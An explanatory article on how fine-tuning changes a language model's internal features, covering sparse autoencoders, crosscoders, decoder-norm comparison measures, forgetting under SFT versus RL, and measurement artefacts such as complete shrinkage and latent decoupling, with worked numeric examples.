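# How much fine-tuning changes a language model's features, and what this means for the abilities it keeps

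## What changes inside a language model when it is fine-tuned?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the network on a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning is further training on narrower data, such as conversations or solved mathematics problems. The model before fine-tuning is called the base model, even if it already follows instructions.

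Fine-tuning usually improves the skill it targets, but it can damage others. For example, a model that gets better at mathematics may get worse at common-sense questions. This damage is severe in some fine-tuned models and almost absent in others. One way to look for the reason is to compare the concepts a model represents internally before and after fine-tuning.

### The residual stream and its features

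Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The model carries a vector, or list of numbers, for each token through these layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer multiplies the stream by a matrix, computes something from the result, and adds its output back to the stream. The stream at any layer is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The stream's value for a given token at a given layer is an activation.

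The individual numbers in an activation mean little. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that stand for concepts. A feature's strength is how much of its direction an activation contains.

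Take a stream with only two dimensions. Suppose "French text" points along (1, 0) and "cookery" along (0.6, 0.8). A token in a French recipe might have French at strength 3 and cookery at strength 1:

3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 0.8)

The raw numbers 3.6 and 0.8 show neither strength. Someone who knows the two directions can recover both.

Real models seem to represent many more features than they have dimensions, an idea known as superposition. The features' directions cannot all be at right angles, so they interfere with each other a little. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) explains that this interference stays tolerable if only a few features are active at a time.

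Features can represent quite specific concepts. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Nearly all of the feature's strongest activations were on references to the bridge. It also activated more weakly on similar bridges and other tourist attractions, so even a feature this specific is not limited to one concept.

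### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

In the example the directions came for free. In practice researchers have to learn them from millions of activations, and the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train separately on the activations of the model under study. It has two parts. The encoder multiplies an activation by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets anything negative to zero. This gives a list of strengths, one for each feature in a large dictionary, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then multiplies each strength by that feature's own vector and adds everything up:

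$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its decoder vector, $b$ is a constant vector, and $\hat{x}$ should come out close to the original activation $x$. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which increases when more features are active or when they activate more strongly. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

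The French recipe shows what the penalty does. If we add a third direction, (0, 1), to the dictionary, the activation (3.6, 0.8) can also be described exactly as 3.6 of the first direction plus 0.8 of the third. All three directions have length 1, so the penalty is 3 + 1 = 4 for the original description and 3.6 + 0.8 = 4.4 for the new one, which favours the original. The penalty also includes the length of the decoder vector, $\|d_i\|$, because otherwise the SAE could halve a feature's strength and double its vector, which would halve that feature's penalty without changing the reconstruction.

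Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. That is good enough to be useful, but up to 35% of the variance is unexplained, so any statement about "the features of a model" describes only the part that the dictionary captured.

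### Why two dictionaries do not line up

If we train one SAE on the base model and another on the fine-tuned model, we can't tell what changed by comparing feature 2026 in the first with feature 2026 in the second, because the order of the features in a dictionary is arbitrary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) illustrates this with a thought experiment. If we shuffle the features of a trained SAE, every feature gets a new number, but the SAE still computes exactly the same function.

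Shuffling alone would be easy to undo by pairing features that point the same way. Paulo and Belrose tried this with SAEs trained on the same model and data, differing only in their random starting values, and found that most features had no close counterpart. They counted a feature as shared if comparing encoder vectors and comparing decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). By this measure, 42% of features were shared in a dictionary of about 32,000 for the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% in one of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B.

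In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on one layer of the older model GPT-2. They found that a feature reappeared, on average, in about three quarters of the other runs. The features that almost never reappeared contributed little individually, but together they filled much the same region of the activation space in every run. The SAEs often seem to have learned the same region but represented it with different axes.

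When researchers train a separate dictionary on each model, a feature may seem to be missing after fine-tuning only because the second dictionary started from different random numbers. Researchers therefore often use a crosscoder, a single dictionary that they train on both models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*.

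### Imitation, distillation and reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the later training of language models into supervised fine-tuning, tuning to human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Most work on features and forgetting compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good answers to prompts, both collected by the developer. Training raises the probability that the model gives to each token of each answer. The loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so a token with a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 and one with a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6. SFT therefore has the strongest effect where the given answer is least like what the model would have written.

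Distillation here means SFT on answers written by a stronger model. The best-known examples come from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), DeepSeek fine-tuned existing models of 7 and 8 billion parameters (weights) on about 800,000 samples from its much larger model DeepSeek-R1, and applied no reinforcement learning to the small models. This is easy to miss because R1 itself is famous for reinforcement learning and people call the whole family "reasoning models". *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (Baek and Tegmark, 2025) examines the features of the smaller models, so it studies the effects of imitating R1's answers.

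In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts instead of learning from example answers. A reward scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. The reward is "verifiable" when a simple check can supply it. In the simplest version, given in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise.

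A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model samples a group of answers, and each answer $i$ gets an advantage, its reward $r_i$ relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model tries a question four times and gets it right once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct answer and lowers the probability of those in the wrong answers. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so the rewards contribute nothing to the update. GRPO also limits the incentive to change probabilities in a single update,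 and it usually adds a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model.

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied this method directly to a pretrained model, sampling 16 answers to each question and rewarding correct results and proper formatting. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

RL trains a model on text sampled from the model itself, called on-policy data, so it practises on things it was already somewhat likely to write. Ordinary SFT uses a fixed set of answers from elsewhere. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) note in *RL's Razor* that RL, unlike SFT, also learns from wrong answers, by lowering their probability. SFT gives more guidance, because it specifies every token of a solution, while this kind of RL supplies one number for the whole attempt.

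### Forgetting and how to measure it

Forgetting means that a fine-tuned model performs worse than the base model on tasks outside the fine-tuning data. The standard test is to run both models on benchmarks unrelated to that data. Shenfeld and colleagues used six, including MMLU (exam questions across many subjects), HumanEval (programming) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that SFT raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 from 40.0 to 69.2. Its score on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, fell from 77.6 to 30.1. A version they trained with RL on the same data scored 76.1 on CommonsenseQA, close to the original model's score.

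Their other model, Qwen3-4B, shows how such numbers can be misleading. CommonsenseQA offers five options per question, so guessing alone earns 20. The base model scored 20.1, so it had no measurable ability to lose on this test, and SFT moved its score only to 19.6. On the science test SciQ, SFT lowered its score from 78.5 to 51.8.

An average score can also hide forgetting, because a model that loses ten correct answers and gains ten new ones scores the same as before. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares answers question by question, and defines forgetting as the share of questions that were answered correctly before and incorrectly after. It also subtracts the amount expected from random guessing. Two models that both guess at random on two-option questions will show 25% "forgetting" between them, since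 the first gets half the questions right and the second gets half of those wrong.

It remains unclear whether a wrong answer after fine-tuning means that the model has lost the knowledge or that the old prompt no longer elicits it. Harmon and colleagues concede that their measure cannot distinguish between the two.

### KL divergence

Benchmarks register only whether an answer is right. KL divergence measures how far the probabilities themselves have moved. For a distribution $p$ and a second one $q$ over the same outcomes,

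$$KL(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose the base model answers a question "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each. If the fine-tuned model gives 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence from base to fine-tuned is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02 with natural logarithms. If it gives 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51, which is about twenty-five times as large as in the first case, although the probabilities have changed only four times as much.

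KL divergence depends on which model comes first. Swapping the two models in the second case gives 0.37. Shenfeld and colleagues put the base model first and average over prompts from the new task, whereas the model being trained comes first in the GRPO penalty. KL figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

### Four kinds of change

There are at least four ways to measure how much fine-tuning changed a model. One can compare the weights, which are the only thing training alters directly. One can also compare the activations those weights produce on the same text, the features a dictionary finds in the activations, or the output probabilities.

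These kinds of change need not occur together. The rotation that Elhage and colleagues describe would change a great many weights and every activation but leave the output probabilities exactly the same, with a KL divergence of zero. Each concept would keep its strength but be represented by a new direction. Conversely, a model's behavior could change without any change in the features that Baek and Tegmark measure. They read features halfway up the network, where activations depend only on the layers below, so their dictionary would show no change if fine-tuning altered only the upper layers. Real fine-tuning is unlikely to match either extreme, but these cases show that a link between one kind of change and another has to be established by experiment.

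There are two main candidate explanations for forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues tie it to output probabilities, specifically to KL divergence on the new task, while Shi and colleagues explain it through the model's features. The feature account is attractive because features have readable meanings, whereas a KL divergence is only a number. In an encouraging early result, Baek and Tegmark found that base and distilled models shared most of their features, which suggests that there may be fairly few differences to inspect.

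Still, it is an open question whether the size of the change in a model's features predicts which abilities the model keeps. A model might gain a thousand features for algebra and answer common-sense questions as well as before. Weakening a single feature, however, could harm a dozen abilities that depend on it.

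## How are a feature's norms in two models compared?

Each feature in a crosscoder's shared dictionary has one activation strength on a given token and two decoder vectors, one for the base model and one for the fine-tuned model. Researchers compare the lengths of these vectors, called decoder norms, to see whether fine-tuning changed the feature.

### The two-model crosscoder

Training needs pairs of activations. Both models read the same text, and for each token the researcher records the residual stream at the same layer of each model, usually about halfway up. The crosscoder works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it has a separate encoder matrix for each model and adds the two results before setting negative values to zero (the function called ReLU):

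$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(W^{base}_{enc}\,a^{base}(x) + W^{ft}_{enc}\,a^{ft}(x) + b_{enc}\right)$$

This gives one list of strengths for the pair. Two decoders then turn that single list back into two activations, one for each model $m$:

$$\hat{a}^{m}(x) = b^{m} + \sum_k f_k(x)\, d^{\,m}_k$$

Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty, in which each feature's strength multiplies the sum of its two decoder norms:

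$$\sum_{m}\|a^{m} - \hat{a}^{m}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k(x)\left(\|d^{base}_k\| + \|d^{ft}_k\|\right)$$

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the model from the French recipe example on cookbooks. In the base model "French text" points along (1, 0) and "cookery" along (0.6, 0.8), both with length 1. After fine-tuning, French is unchanged but the model writes cookery three times as strongly, along (1.8, 2.4), which has length 3. On the recipe token, with French at 3 and cookery at 1, the base model's activation is still (3.6, 0.8). The fine-tuned model's is

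3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1.8, 2.4) = (4.8, 2.4)

A crosscoder that has learned these directions uses the same strengths, 3 for French and 1 for cookery, to reconstruct both activations exactly. Before multiplication by λ, the penalty is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 for French and 1 × (1 + 3) = 4 for cookery, for a total of 10.

A single decoder norm means little by itself. If the crosscoder halved the cookery feature's strength and doubled both of its decoder vectors, their norms would rise from 1 and 3 to 2 and 6, but the reconstructions, the penalty and the ratio between the norms would stay the same. So researchers compare a feature's norm in one model with its norm in the other, rather than with other features' norms.

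The text used to train a crosscoder determines which features its dictionary can contain. Baek and Tegmark wanted to find features for reasoning, so they trained their crosscoders on 200 million tokens of mathematics, science and code solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, plus 200 million tokens of general text. Shi and colleagues used the same two datasets and shuffled them together before training.

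### Why the penalty adds the two norms

One could also train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the two models' activations, concatenated into one vector. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) points out that the reconstruction would be the same as the crosscoder's and only the sparsity penalty would differ. The autoencoder's penalty would use the norm of the feature's concatenated decoder vector, $\sqrt{\|d^{base}\|^2 + \|d^{ft}\|^2}$, while the crosscoder's uses the sum of the two separate norms, $\|d^{base}\| + \|d^{ft}\|$.

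The two penalties differ most when one of the vectors is short. Suppose a feature has a norm of 3 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the base model. The summed penalty uses the sum of the norms, 3.1, so removing the short vector lowers it by 0.1. The ordinary penalty uses the length of the two vectors concatenated, about 3.0017, so removing the short vector lowers it by only 0.0017, about sixty times less. If the short vector slightly improves the base model's reconstruction, training with the ordinary penalty will probably keep it, while training with the summed penalty may reduce it to zero.

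Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, describe summing the norms separately as a deliberate design choice. They report that it leads to features with a substantial norm in only one model, and that a joint norm does not. However, Lindsey and colleagues note that the joint norm gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active features, and recommend it when model-specific features are of no interest. Summing the norms separately also pushes them toward zero, which can produce model-specific features that are not real.

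### Turning two norms into one number

The simplest measure is the ratio of the two norms. Baek and Tegmark call it the relative decoder norm (RDN):

$$RDN = \frac{\|d^{ft}\|}{\|d^{base}\|}$$

The ratio is awkward to plot, because features that are stronger in the base model are squeezed between 0 and 1 while the others spread from 1 to infinity. The normalized relative norm (NRN) puts both kinds on the same scale:

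$$NRN = \frac{RDN}{1 + RDN} = \frac{\|d^{ft}\|}{\|d^{base}\| + \|d^{ft}\|}$$

A feature's norms in the two models can be compared by computing the fine-tuned model's share of their total. A share of 0.5 means the norms are equal, 1 means only the fine-tuned model has the feature, and 0 means only the base model has it. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) uses the base model's share instead, so a value near 1 there marks a feature of the base model.

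Minder and colleagues use a different formula, the relative norm difference. It divides the gap between the norms by the larger one, then shifts the result to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\Delta_{norm} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\|d^{ft}\| - \|d^{base}\|}{\max(\|d^{ft}\|, \|d^{base}\|)} + 1\right)$$

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses the same formula to compare two models with different architectures, neither of which was fine-tuned from the other.

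The cookery feature has a norm of 3 in the fine-tuned model and 1 in the base model. Its relative decoder norm is 3/1 = 3, and its NRN is 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75. Its relative norm difference is ½ × ((3 − 1)/3 + 1), or about 0.83. The base model's share, as Kassem and colleagues would compute it, is 0.25. The French feature has a relative decoder norm of 1 and scores 0.5 on the other three measures.

NRN and the relative norm difference agree only at 0, 0.5 and 1, so any other cutoff value corresponds to a different ratio between the feature's two norms on each scale. Converting all cutoffs to these ratios makes them easier to compare.

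| Source | Cutoff | Ratio of the norms | Same cutoff as NRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | fine-tuned-specific: NRN above 0.8 | more than 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| Minder and colleagues | fine-tuned-specific: norm difference above 0.9 | more than 5 to 1 | 0.83 |
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | model-specific: share above 0.95 or below 0.05 | more than 19 to 1 | 0.95 or 0.05 |
| Minder and colleagues | shared: norm difference 0.4 to 0.6 | at most 5 to 4 | 0.44 to 0.56 |

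Minder and colleagues' cutoff of 0.9 requires a ratio of 5 to 1, which is only a little stricter than the 4 to 1 required by Shi and colleagues' cutoff of 0.8. The cutoff of 0.95 is far stricter than either. The cookery feature, at 3 to 1, is not model-specific by any of these rules, nor is it shared by Minder and colleagues' rule. A count of only model-specific and shared features leaves out features like this one, even though a threefold change in strength might matter a good deal.

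### Comparing three models at once

Shi and colleagues compared SFT with RL by training one crosscoder on the base and SFT models and another on the base and RL models. The features in the two dictionaries are not matched to each other, for the same reason that those in two separate sparse autoencoders are not. If each crosscoder shows a new feature, it is hard to tell whether SFT and RL have produced the same one.

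They therefore also trained a crosscoder on all three models, with three encoders, three decoders and a penalty that adds three norms. Their Model Attribution Score (MAS) is each model's share of the total. For the SFT model it is

$$MAS_{SFT} = \frac{\|d^{SFT}\|}{\|d^{base}\| + \|d^{SFT}\| + \|d^{RL}\|}$$

The three scores add up to 1, so a feature with equal norms in all three models scores one third for each, not 0.5. If cookery has norms of 1 in the base model, 3 in the SFT model and 1 in the RL model, its scores are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The SFT model's norm is still three times the base model's, but its score is 0.6, whereas the NRN was 0.75. A feature that SFT and RL both added could have norms of 0, 1 and 1, which give scores of 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Two separate crosscoders could not show this pattern.

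### What the norms leave out

Two vectors can have the same length but point in different directions. In the rotated model described earlier, every feature would count as "shared", with an NRN of 0.5, despite its new direction. A crosscoder can represent two such directions as one feature because it groups them by the tokens on which they are active. Researchers check whether the direction changed by computing the cosine similarity between the feature's two decoder vectors.

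Most shared features point in nearly the same direction in both models, but the proportion depends partly on the crosscoder. Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. In the one trained with the loss given above, 90% of shared features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between the two models. The proportion was 61% in the other, which used BatchTopK. BatchTopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of tokens and has no sparsity penalty in its loss.

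A decoder norm also doesn't measure how often a feature is active. A feature that fires on one token in a hundred and one that fires on one in a million can have the same NRN, and they count equally in a histogram. In crosscoders for smaller relatives of Claude 3 Sonnet, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that model-specific features fired about ten times as often as shared ones. At that rate, if 1% of all features were model-specific, they would account for about 9% of all feature activity. A small count of changed features can therefore understate their share of the models' feature activity.

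The crosscoder computes one strength for both models, so it cannot directly record that a concept was active on a token in one model but not in the other. If fine-tuning changes when a model uses a concept but not how strongly the model represents it, the NRN may not show the change.

If fine-tuning makes all of a model's activations 20% longer, every unchanged feature will have a ratio of about 1.2 and an NRN of about 0.55. Minder and colleagues saw this effect in Gemma 2 2B, where the chat model's larger activations shifted the whole distribution of NRNs toward the chat model. One remedy is to rescale the activations before training, as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does by giving both models' activations the same median length. Removing uniform lengthening this way helps find individual features that changed, but the comparison can no longer show whether the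 activations as a whole changed size.

The L2 norm of a vector is its length, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Baek and Tegmark compute the NRN from L1 norms, as do Shi and colleagues, while Minder and colleagues and Kassem and colleagues use L2 norms. Suppose a feature's vector is (5, 0) in the base model and (3, 4) in the fine-tuned model. Both vectors have an L2 norm of 5, so the NRN is 5/(5 + 5) = 0.5. Their L1 norms are 5 and 7, so the NRN is 7/(5 + 7) ≈ 0.58. The L1 version is therefore slightly affected by changes in direction, though it is meant to measure strength. For vectors with thousands of entries of ordinary sizes, the two norms will usually give nearly the same NRN, but they can give different results when a few very large entries dominate.

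Comparing norms can reveal a changed concept only if the crosscoder has a feature for it, and a crosscoder can completely miss a change that is small and rare. Kassem and colleagues studied models after narrow fine-tuning, for example on documents that teach a false fact. Only a few features can be active on each token, so a feature that slightly improves the reconstruction on a handful of tokens loses its place to shared features that help everywhere. An NRN histogram without a right-hand tail is therefore weak evidence that narrow fine-tuning changed nothing. To catch such changes, Kassem and colleagues add a term to the loss that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the two models' activations using only features outside a reserved shared group. They then rank those features by relative decoder norm and examine the top three.

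### The usual pattern: most features stay near 0.5

Lindsey and colleagues trained the first crosscoder of this kind on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Its 1 million features formed three clear groups by relative norm: shared, specific to the base model and specific to the fine-tuned model. The two model-specific groups had 4,000 to 5,000 features each, or about 1% of the total together.

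Some of the base-specific features represented human-assistant conversations that conflict with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. Lindsey and colleagues warn that they picked the examples by hand and that most model-specific features had no obvious meaning.

Nearly all of the shared features had closely aligned decoder vectors, but for a few thousand the similarity was very low or even negative. The authors suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, though they did not investigate further. Counting changed features by norm alone would miss these few thousand, which is a sizeable number compared with the 8,000 to 10,000 model-specific features.

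Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) soon repeated the experiment independently on Gemma 2 2B in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. They too found three groups of features, with the shared features mostly aligned across the two models. Of 16,384 features, about 225 were specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. When they checked alignment, they counted a feature as shared if its relative norm was between 0.3 and 0.7, so its norm could be more than twice as large in one model as in the other.

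Minder and colleagues later analysed this same crosscoder with their own cutoffs and counted 265 chat-specific and 98 base-specific features, with another 1,369 in neither of those groups nor the shared one. They also trained a larger crosscoder, with 73,728 features, on the same layer and with the same kind of loss. In it, 3,176 features were chat-specific, or 4.3% of the dictionary, compared with 1.6% in the smaller one. The models were the same, but the larger crosscoder was also trained on text in Gemma's official chat format, where many chat-specific features are active, and the smaller one was not. The percentage of model-specific features therefore depends as much on the crosscoder as on the fine-tuning, so it is unsafe to compare percentages across papers.

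The balance between "lost" and "gained" features is also hard to interpret. Fine-tuning seems to add more features than it removes in Gemma, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found almost equal numbers of each in Anthropic's models, and the interpretable features in the two groups were active in similar contexts. They consider it a plausible explanation that fine-tuning slightly changed when a concept is active, and the crosscoder recorded the old and new versions as separate features. If so, many of the lost and gained features represent the same concepts.

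Baek and Tegmark trained crosscoders with 32,768 features on three Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and their R1-distilled versions. Most features had an NRN near 0.5, and the number of features fell roughly exponentially toward each end of the range. The 100 features with the highest NRN included some for noticing a possible mistake, often at the word "wait", and some for checking a result.

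This distribution differs from the one in Claude 3 Sonnet. If the features form three separate groups, few lie between 0.8 and 0.9, so choosing either value as the cutoff gives nearly the same count of "new" features. An exponential tail has no such gap, and a small change in the cutoff can change the count a lot. Shi and colleagues found tails of the same general shape after both SFT and RL, so the number of "new" features in such work depends heavily on the cutoff.

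The average NRN was clearly highest for the 14-billion-parameter model, and Baek and Tegmark take this as a sign that larger distilled models may have more features of their own. But the average is a poor measure of this because it can rise without any new features. It would be 0.505 if 1% of features had an NRN of 1 and the rest stayed at 0.5, but also if no feature were new and the fine-tuned model's activations were 2% longer. The comparison also includes only one model of each size. The idea that larger models gain more new features is reasonable, but counts of features with an NRN near 1 would support it better than an average.

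Even a feature far out in the tail may not represent a new concept. According to *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), comparing decoder norms is known to be a noisy method, and many of the features it marks as model-specific represent concepts found in both models.

### Reading the fine-tuned model with the base model's dictionary

Researchers can also compare two models without a crosscoder, which takes less compute. They run the fine-tuned model's activations through a sparse autoencoder that was trained on the base model and left unchanged. Each feature then has a single decoder vector and a separate activation strength for each model, whereas a crosscoder gives each feature one shared strength and a decoder vector for each model.

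Lindsey and colleagues explain that the base model's dictionary shows how the fine-tuned model uses existing concepts in new contexts, while a crosscoder is used to find concepts that belong to only one model. The base model's dictionary can show that an old feature is now active on different tokens, but it has no entry for a concept that fine-tuning created.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, applied this method to Gemma 3 1B IT, a small instruction-tuned model with 26 layers. Chopra fine-tuned four separate copies, each on one task:

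- MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another
- GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems
- WildJailbreak, which here served to train refusals of harmful requests
- tool calling, in which the model writes structured requests to other software

The first three copies trained on 2,000 examples each and the fourth on 50. Chopra then ran held-out examples through the original and fine-tuned models, 100 for each of the first three tasks and 13 for tool calling. At each token, Chopra measured the cosine similarity between the two models' activations at layers 7, 13 and 22, and between their lists of feature strengths, which came from Google's published autoencoders for the original model. The results below are for the end of training, with a dictionary of 262,144 features.

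| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The activations stayed very similar while the features diverged, most of all in the late layer. (The paper's introduction gives the lowest value as 0.509 instead of 0.557.) Chopra concludes that the activations appear stable despite a substantial change in meaning.

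Part of the gap between the two measures arises because feature directions overlap. In the cookery example, the activations (3.6, 0.8) and (4.8, 2.4) have a cosine similarity of 0.97. In the base model's dictionary, the strengths go from (3, 1) to (3, 3), and their cosine similarity is only 0.89. The activations are more similar because making cookery stronger also moves the activation further along the French direction, which overlaps with the cookery direction. A real dictionary has many thousands of overlapping directions.

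Two vectors with a cosine of 0.96 are also less similar than one might expect. If they have equal length, the difference between them is 28% as long as either one.

The autoencoder itself can widen the gap. It sets a feature to zero unless the feature's strength exceeds a threshold, so a small shift in the activation can switch a feature on or off. At layer 22, between 59% and 81% of the fall in feature similarity on the three larger tasks happened within the first 400 examples, which fits this explanation. One could test it by adding random noise as large as the shift to the original model's activations and measuring how far feature similarity falls. Chopra reports no such test, so it is unclear how much of the drop to 0.557 reflects a change in what the model represents and how much comes from features near their thresholds.

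Chopra also looked for the main directions in which the activations had moved. At layer 7, the top direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance in the change, depending on the task. At layer 22, it accounted for 17% to 33%. Fine-tuning on one of these tasks therefore moves most activations along much the same line early in the network, while the changes in later layers are more varied. This result is more reliable than the feature similarities because it does not depend on the autoencoder.

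To interpret the directions, Chopra pushed the original activations along the most disruptive ones and recorded which features switched on or off. A language model then sorted those features into categories based on their descriptions. Code features made up 4 of the 10 switched features (40%) at layer 22 for MultiNLI and 5 of the 20 (25%) for GSM8K, although neither task involves programming. Chopra infers that fine-tuning disturbs features unrelated to its goal. That would matter for forgetting, but these counts are small.

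The further claim that safety training is unusual because it acts mainly on early layers has weak support. WildJailbreak had 30 switched features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, while no other task had more at layer 7. But the method takes the ten most affected features for each disruptive direction, so these counts only reflect that WildJailbreak had three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. That difference also comes from a single small model.

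## How much of the measured change comes from the measuring tool?

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The one with the usual sparsity penalty had 3,176 chat-specific features, and the one that used BatchTopK had 134. The models, layer, training text and dictionary size were the same, so the difference comes entirely from the crosscoders. Most of the 3,176 features are artefacts of the usual penalty, which produces false model-specific features in two ways.

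### Complete shrinkage

Researchers call the usual penalty an L1 penalty, because it adds sizes without squaring them, and they call a crosscoder trained with it an L1 crosscoder. (This is a separate matter from whether someone computes the NRN with L1 or L2 norms.)

The simplest case has one feature and one token. Let A be the amount of the feature that a model's activation really contains. Let p be the amount that the crosscoder writes back, which is the feature's strength times its decoder norm in that model. Training minimises

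$$(A - p)^2 + \lambda p$$

The slope of this expression is −2(A − p) + λ, which is zero at p = A − λ/2. If that value is negative, the best p is zero. So the penalty subtracts λ/2 from every feature that starts above λ/2, however large, and sets the rest to zero.

The crosscoder's penalty adds the two norms separately, so the same calculation applies to each model on its own. If λ = 2 and a feature has a strength of 4 in the fine-tuned model and 0.8 in the base model, the crosscoder reconstructs it with strengths of 3 and 0, respectively. The NRN is then 3/(3 + 0) = 1, when it should be 4/(4 + 0.8), or about 0.83.

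That feature is five times as strong in the fine-tuned model, so calling it model-specific is roughly right. The error is larger for weaker features. Strengths of 1.5 and 0.9 become 0.5 and 0, and the NRN is again 1, although the true value is about 0.63 and the feature is less than twice as strong after fine-tuning. Equal strengths stay equal (4 and 4 become 3 and 3), so in this simple case the penalty exaggerates differences but can't create them.

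Minder and colleagues call this error complete shrinkage. A real crosscoder must use one decoder vector for all tokens, and its features overlap, so the loss will not be exactly λ/2. But the missing part of the feature is still in the base model's activation and ends up in the crosscoder's reconstruction error, where researchers can look for it.

### Latent decoupling

The other error can occur even when a concept has not changed. Suppose both models represent "cookery" along the same direction with a norm of 1, and a recipe token contains it at strength 3. The penalty for a single shared feature is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. The crosscoder could instead learn two cookery features, one with a decoder vector only in the base model and one only in the fine-tuned model. Both are active at strength 3 on the recipe token, so their total penalty is also 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 6.

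The reconstruction and the penalty are both the same, so the loss does not favor the shared feature. But the histogram now shows one feature at 0 and one at 1 instead of a single feature at 0.5, as if fine-tuning had removed cookery and then added it back.

Splitting an unchanged concept into two features uses two places in a dictionary of limited size, which should discourage it. But splitting can save a place when the two models use the concept on partly different tokens. Suppose both models activate a cookery concept on recipes, but only the fine-tuned model activates it on restaurant reviews and only the base model activates it on chemistry instructions. An accurate dictionary needs three features: a shared one for recipes, a fine-tuned-only one for reviews and a base-only one for chemistry. Two split features, one for each model, reconstruct the activations just as well for the same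 penalty and use one fewer place. The fine-tuned-only feature is then active on recipes too, even though the base model also has the concept there.

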